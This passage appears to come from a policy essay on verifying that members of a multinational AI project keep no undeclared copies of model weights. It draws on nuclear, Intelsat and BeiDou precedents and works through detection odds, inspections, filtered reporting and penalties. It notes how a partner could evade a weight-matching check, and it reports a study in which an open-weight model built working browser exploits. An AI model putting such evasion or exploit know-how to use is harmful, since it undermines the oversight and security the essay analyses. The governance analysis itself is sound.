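BeiDou's history also weakens the accusation. *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* (Wilson, 2017) dates the programme to 1994, nine years before the Galileo agreement. China's military had worried about depending on foreign navigation signals since at least the mid-1980s. The partnership probably gave China useful contacts and experience, but the evidence doesn't show that BeiDou depended on it.

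No declaration would have settled the dispute, because China had already announced its system and bought the clocks with Swiss approval. Finding a Swiss clock in a Chinese satellite would have shown an inspector only that China had used what it bought. The inspector would have needed a record of what Chinese engineers knew in 2003 to show what they had learned from working with Europeans.

### Intelsat's open files

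Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964, avoided such disputes because its first agreements promised members free access to all its inventions and technical data. Members could also own their ground stations, and engineers from more experienced members taught others how to build them. Keeping the manuals was a benefit of membership, so there was no loss to detect.

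The United States shared some satellite technology with its Intelsat partners, but it controlled the launch rockets, which could also have served as missiles, and restricted information about military satellites. According to *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, access to the technology it did share was one of the main reasons European governments joined. Those governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology.

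Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, but its openness did not prevent regional competitors such as Eutelsat and ArabSat from emerging in the 1980s. Shared technical data may have helped some of them, though cheaper technology and local demand would probably have produced competitors anyway. For an AGI project, the same report suggests giving a few founders full access to the technology and later members less.

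### From a design to a working machine

In the nuclear cases, people who had the knowledge still needed years to build something with it.

| Programme | Starting point | First result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| British bomb | Decision to build it, January 1947 | Test, October 1952 | 5 years 9 months |
| Pakistani enrichment | Khan's departure, December 1975 | First enriched uranium, April 1978 | 2 years 4 months |
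| Pakistani weapons uranium | Same | Enough for one weapon, mid-1980s | About 10 years |
| Hidden 4-bit model | Copy on a drive | Model loaded on a server at 1 GB per second | About 8 minutes |

Someone who steals a centrifuge design needs special steel, precision bearings and a factory to make thousands of machines. Each of these can attract attention, and in 1978 British MPs raised questions about electrical equipment sold to Pakistan. Running stolen model weights takes only chips and code, and one server is enough for the 4-bit version. A project that copied Urenco's tolerance for small leaks would therefore take a much larger risk than Urenco did.

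Know-how about training is more like the centrifuge design, because whoever has it must still gather the data and run thousands of chips for months. Methods for finding large undeclared clusters could reveal that work. But the delay would be shorter than Pakistan's, because a former partner may already own a suitable data centre and can buy more chips as finished products.

### Would a joint project spread the technology anyway?

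One objection to multinational AI projects is that they will spread the technology whatever safeguards they adopt. If nine members each send 100 researchers and 5% of them leave every year, 45 people a year take the project's methods to new employers. Critics in Washington made a similar argument about Galileo, fearing that it would be almost impossible to keep the technology from reaching China. The cases of Britain, France and Khan all suggest that the objection is right about know-how.

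But some of this spread would happen without a joint project. Decades ago, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly develop a centrifuge plant, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. Help from more experienced countries would speed this up. A fair test of a joint AI project is therefore how much sooner it would enable its members and their former staff to build dangerous models. No one seems to have measured this.

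Supporters can also reply that some spread of technology is desirable. *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* argues that sharing some technologies could prevent too much power from ending up in a few hands, while a small class of technologies that favour attackers may need tight restrictions. It leaves open how to do both. Intelsat could share satellite technology while the Americans kept the rockets, because satellites and rockets were separate machines. The same AI training methods, however, can produce both a model that designs medicines and one that designs weapons. A project could share its methods and guard the finished weights, but this gives little protection against a member that can afford its own training run.

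The other reply is that membership gives countries less reason to defect. Britain's nuclear history offers some support for this. The United States ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Britain built its own bomb. They resumed close cooperation in 1958, and in 1962 Britain stopped making highly enriched uranium for its military and relied on American supplies. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, Britain's current plan to resume production appears to come from doubts about whether those supplies will continue.

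BeiDou is weaker support, because China wanted a navigation system that no foreign government could switch off, and a seat on Galileo's governing body would not have provided one. Europe's refusal to give China a seat may still have hardened its position. Membership probably does more for countries that mainly want to use the model or share in its profits than for those that want to be able to manage without their partners.

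Allowing such members to develop models independently may be safer than forbidding it. The agreement could let any member train its own model with what its staff have learned, if it registers its random starting weights and keeps its training records. A member that wants insurance against its partners could then get it lawfully, though at far greater expense than by hiding a copy of the joint model.

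## How much assurance is enough

No known method would reliably find a model copy on a drive that stays in a safe. Partners that insist on certainty therefore can't let anyone in the project handle plaintext weights. The others have to decide how much doubt to accept, a question that arms control negotiators argued about for decades.

### Adequate verification

Cold War verification experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied an absolute capability that nobody could have (Congressional Research Service, 1982). They asked instead whether verification was adequate, and rated their confidence from very low to high.

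A 1985 book from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concludes that the only workable standard of adequacy is the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Under this standard, inspectors don't have to catch every small violation. The IAEA can overlook a missing kilogram of uranium because a bomb takes about 25. But a single hidden copy of an AI model is a complete working model, and its holder can make more. Partners in an AI project would therefore have to define significance by what the model can do. One copy of a model that can design weapons would be significant, while a forgotten tape with a weak early checkpoint might not matter much.

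Technical evidence can't settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Standards can also change when the government changes. According to SIPRI, three American presidents reported excellent compliance with the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles, and the Reagan administration then rejected the agreements on the same evidence. It wanted a stricter standard, "effective" verification. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* defended the change by arguing that Soviet violations, such as the new SS-25 missile, had often been militarily significant. SIPRI objects that a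 standard under which every violation matters equally worsens political tensions and won't survive them. Partners in a joint project would do well to write a numerical standard into the founding agreement, such as a 90% chance of finding a copy in use within 60 days, before anyone has a particular suspect in mind.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the other partners think there is a 10% chance that one member kept a copy. Among 1,000 such members, 100 would have a copy and 900 wouldn't. Checks that catch half of the copies would miss 50, and 950 members would pass, so the chance that a member who passed has a copy would be 50 ÷ 950, or about 5.3%. Checks that catch 90% would miss ten, and that chance would be 10 ÷ 910, or about 1.1%.

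These figures are for one member. If each of nine partners has a 5% chance of holding a copy, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%

To bring the chance that at least one member has a copy from 37% to below 5%, the partners would have to reduce the estimated chance for each member to less than 0.6%. Starting from 10% per member, that takes checks that catch about 95% of copies. These figures assume that members decide independently, which is questionable because another American ban on foreign access could persuade several to keep copies at once. If members tend to act together, the chance that anyone has a copy is below 37%, but there are likely to be more copies when anyone does.

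A second check helps only if it can find copies the first one missed. Two independent checks that each catch half of the copies would lower the probability that a partner kept one from 10% to 2.7% if neither finds anything. If both checks examine only network traffic, both will miss a copy on a drive that is never connected to the network, so the second adds no assurance about such copies.

The detection rate in these examples is invented, but partners could measure it. One partner could hide 20 dummy models at its own sites and let the inspectors search. If they found ten, the estimated detection rate would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 73%. A clean result in a real inspection would then lower the 10% prior probability of a retained copy to between 3% and 7.5%. Daley recommends joint tests like this before governments commit to positions. An international group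 of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later went into the nuclear test ban treaty's verification system, but he thinks AI will need much shorter testing cycles.

The tests should also measure false alarms. If an honest partner has a 5% chance a year of triggering one, perhaps through a miscounted backup, nine honest partners together have a 37% chance a year of triggering at least one. SIPRI warns that a system designed to guarantee detection detects too much and accumulates ambiguous findings, which undermines the confidence it was supposed to create.

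### When detection comes too late

If inspectors visit every 90 days and each visit has a 50% chance of finding a violation, they will take 135 days on average to find one that starts at a random moment. That would have been soon enough to catch Pakistan's centrifuge programme before it enriched any uranium, which took over two years, but a server can load the 4-bit model in minutes. Monthly visits would cut the average to 45 days, which is still far too long if the partner wants the model for one cyberattack.

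By the time inspectors find an undeclared copy, the partner could have sent the file to an ally that may never have signed the agreement. Inspectors who find stolen uranium can usually take it back, but Daley says that discovering a forbidden model after someone has trained and copied it "provides information, not a warning".

Discovering a hidden copy late still has some use. The other partners can stop sending new models, fix the software that the copy might attack, and look for whoever else received it. How much this helps depends on what the partner did with the copy. If a ministry secretly used it to translate documents for four months, a penalty could probably make up for most of the damage. If a model could do serious harm in a day, partners should put most of their effort into preventing copies, by encrypting the weights before they reach the host.

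### How quickly a copy loses its value

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI tests into a single score. According to Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) came out. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 174 on 9 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A partner that had secretly kept a model as good as Fable 5 would have been 11.5 points behind Fable 5.2 after five months, or about ten months of progress at the average rate.

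A secret copy also stops being exclusive when developers release equally good open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best proprietary ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports a gap of six to seven months for cyber abilities. If the project's model is about as good as the leading commercial ones, a hidden copy might therefore give its holder an advantage for only three to seven months. A project would have more to lose if its model were well ahead of the market or trained on rare data.

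The partners could save effort by agreeing to stop looking for copies of a model once anyone can download another model with the same dangerous abilities.

A model that has fallen behind can still do harm. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that Barry ranks six to seven months behind on cyber. The model analyzed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and produced working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Bogaart and colleagues report that the researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome. Users eventually receive each fix, but new ones keep coming, so an old model can go on using the same method. Knowledge about pathogens would probably stay useful even longer, because the human body can't be patched like software.

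The holder can also improve an old copy. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and 25 days later released R1, which it made by further training V3's base version. R1 scores 139.7 on Epoch AI's index and V3 scores 133.1, a gain of 6.6 points that equals nearly six months of progress at the frontier. A partner with a two-year-old copy could apply every training method published since, though each successive method would probably add less.

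A commercial rival that keeps a copy should therefore expect its advantage to disappear within a year. A model that can help with attacks stays dangerous much longer. A copy also keeps its value much longer for a government that wants insurance against losing access, since even an outdated model is better than none.

### What a search would expose

Partners could raise the chance of detection by letting inspectors look at everything. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom agree to this. In their theory, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two sides can't make a deal.

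Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspectors could never reassure the world, and this contributed to the war of 2003. So a partner that keeps inspectors out of its defence ministry may be protecting only the ministry's ordinary secrets, not an undeclared model copy. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers managed to limit the building of large warships, which spies could monitor without inspections, but failed to limit armies and air forces.

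Inspecting for a file of weights would probably be far more intrusive than inspecting for a battleship. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when the forbidden item is small, quick to make and similar to civilian goods, and more dangerous to the host when other secrets are in the same place. Missile silos are large and distinctive, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley takes this comparison from Vaynman and Volpe, whose *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation. Storage is even harder to inspect than fermenters because every organisation has it. To rule out a 500 GB file in a defence ministry, inspectors would have to read drives that also contain war plans. At a company, they would see customers' data and perhaps the weights of a competing model.

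The theory is also somewhat too optimistic for this case. Coe and Vaynman argue that if monitoring gave away no other secrets, a deal would always be possible, because inspectors with unlimited access would be certain to detect cheating. But inspectors with unlimited access to a whole country could still miss a memory card. Coe and Vaynman also assume that the other side learns immediately when a cheat has finished arming, whereas an administrator could finish copying a file without anyone noticing.

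### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that a technically better monitor can leave fewer deals that both sides would accept, because the problems of verification make one another worse. His example is a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. Records that show whether a run stayed within the rules also reveal other things, such as how often a country's chips break down. Better AI can draw more conclusions from the same records, even those collected years earlier. A state that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the deal point to that doubt and demand stricter verification, which requires more access for inspectors and increases the fear of spying.

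History, including the case of Iraq, supports the first part of this argument. Nobody has tested whether better AI analysis would drive the whole cycle, and the cycle can also run in reverse. In Coe and Vaynman's account of the INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, inspections became acceptable once the two sides saw them as less of a threat to their other secrets.

The problem should be milder in a joint project as long as inspectors stay in the project's own buildings, which hold few secrets unrelated to the model. It returns when a suspicion leads them to seek access to a member's military data centre. The project should therefore keep its machines separate from the members' other systems from the start. SIPRI also thought on-site inspection was most promising at declared sites, and treated it as an axiom that no state will knowingly let foreigners discover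 a violation on its territory.

If inspectors have to enter a sensitive site, the host can offer managed access, letting them in under rules that protect everything irrelevant to the inspection. For example, the host might cover all the racks except one and have its own technician connect the drives that the inspectors pick. Daley would use managed access when other evidence suggests a breach, which would keep such visits rare.

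Filtered reporting goes further by having a program examine the sensitive data and release only the answer to an agreed question. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a human inspector remembers what they see, while both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it keeps only the answer. Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated the idea by running jointly inspected code on data they kept private from one another.

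To search for a hidden copy, such a program could compare the files on a drive with a sample of the shared model's weights and report only whether any matched. A million weights at 16 bits take up 2 MB, a millionth of the model, so a partner that had surrendered the model couldn't rebuild it from the sample. The program would have to keep the sample secret, or the partner could change only those weights in its copy to avoid a match. Harack makes a similar point about tests in general, which people can prepare for if they know the questions.

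Confidential computing might not protect such a program against a state, so Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides guard. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the same option, but reports no consensus on whether checks built into the chips could work between states. The most optimistic estimate was that they would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic was that they would never work. Daley wants designers to measure how much a system reveals over repeated queries, and leaves open whether any system can filter well enough against a state.

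A ministry may agree to let inspectors test its servers if filtering is used, but even a perfect filter would cover only the drives that the host connects and decrypts.

### Making a hidden copy a bad bet

Inspectors may not need to find most copies if the penalty is large enough. Let *b* be the value of a copy to the partner, *d* the chance that the others detect it, and *L* what the partner loses if they do. With contraband that inspectors can seize, the partner enjoys *b* only if it gets away with it, so cheating is a bad bet when

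*dL* > (1 − *d*)*b*

A partner caught with a copy of the weights can hand over one drive and keep another. In the worst case it gets the full benefit whether or not anyone catches it, and the condition becomes

*dL* > *b*, or *L* > *b* ÷ *d*

If the copy is worth $2.8 billion, the projected cost of a leading training run in 2027, the penalty has to exceed these amounts:

| Chance of detection | If inspectors can seize the goods | If the partner keeps the benefit |
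|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.3 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 50% | $2.8 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 5% | $53 billion | $56 billion |

The penalty for keeping an undeclared copy of model weights always has to exceed the copy's full value, even when detection is nearly certain. For material goods, a small fine is enough in that case.

A copy that stays in a safe is the hardest kind to find, but it may also be worth less to its owner. A partner that sees a 10% chance of ever needing its copy might value it at $280 million. If the chance of detection is 5%, a penalty above $5.6 billion would then be enough to deter that partner. The same penalty would deter a partner that uses its copy and has a 50% chance of getting caught.

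False alarms limit how far penalties can make up for weak detection. If an honest partner has a chance *f* of being wrongly convicted, the condition becomes (*d* − *f*)*L* > *b*, because honest partners also risk the penalty. With a 5% chance of detection, a 1% chance of a false conviction and a copy worth $2.8 billion, the penalty has to exceed $70 billion. An honest partner would then lose more than $700 million on average, and no government would join on those terms.

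Inspectors also have to keep inspecting. Suppose an inspection costs $10 million and has a 50% chance of finding a copy if there is one, and finding it is worth $500 million to the other partners. The inspection pays for itself only if the chance of a copy is above 4%. A partner could cheat slightly less often than that without giving the others a reason to inspect. Raising the penalty doesn't change that threshold, and may only lead inspectors to visit less often. The simplest solution is to set a minimum number of inspections in the founding agreement, so that the others can't save money by skipping them.

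Fines are a weak threat against a state, which can refuse to pay, but the project can stop sending it new models without its consent. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, too, a detected cheat loses its share of the deal's value, so a more valuable deal deters more cheating. Rapid progress strengthens the threat of expulsion because an expelled member's copy falls further behind every month. If new models are worth $1.5 billion a year to a member that expects to receive them for five more years, expulsion costs it $7.5 billion. That exceeds the $5.6 billion in both earlier examples but is far below $56 billion.

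The threat of expulsion does not deter a partner that plans to leave anyway, or that believes the current model is good enough to give it a lasting lead. Daley accepts a similar limit on his own proposal, which appeals to states only if they doubt that a lead would last. Expelling a member that hosts half the data centres would also hurt the others, so that member might not take the threat seriously.

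Threatening to cut off access can encourage copying, because a member that fears losing access has more reason to keep an insurance copy. The agreement should therefore guarantee deliveries to every member unless a jointly run procedure has found that member in breach, so that no single government can stop them at will. Daley favours graduated consequences, starting with measures such as extra inspections. A joint project could add delayed deliveries as an intermediate step. At the current pace, waiting six months for the next model would leave a member about seven points behind on Epoch's index. The other members would probably be much more willing to impose a delay than an expulsion.
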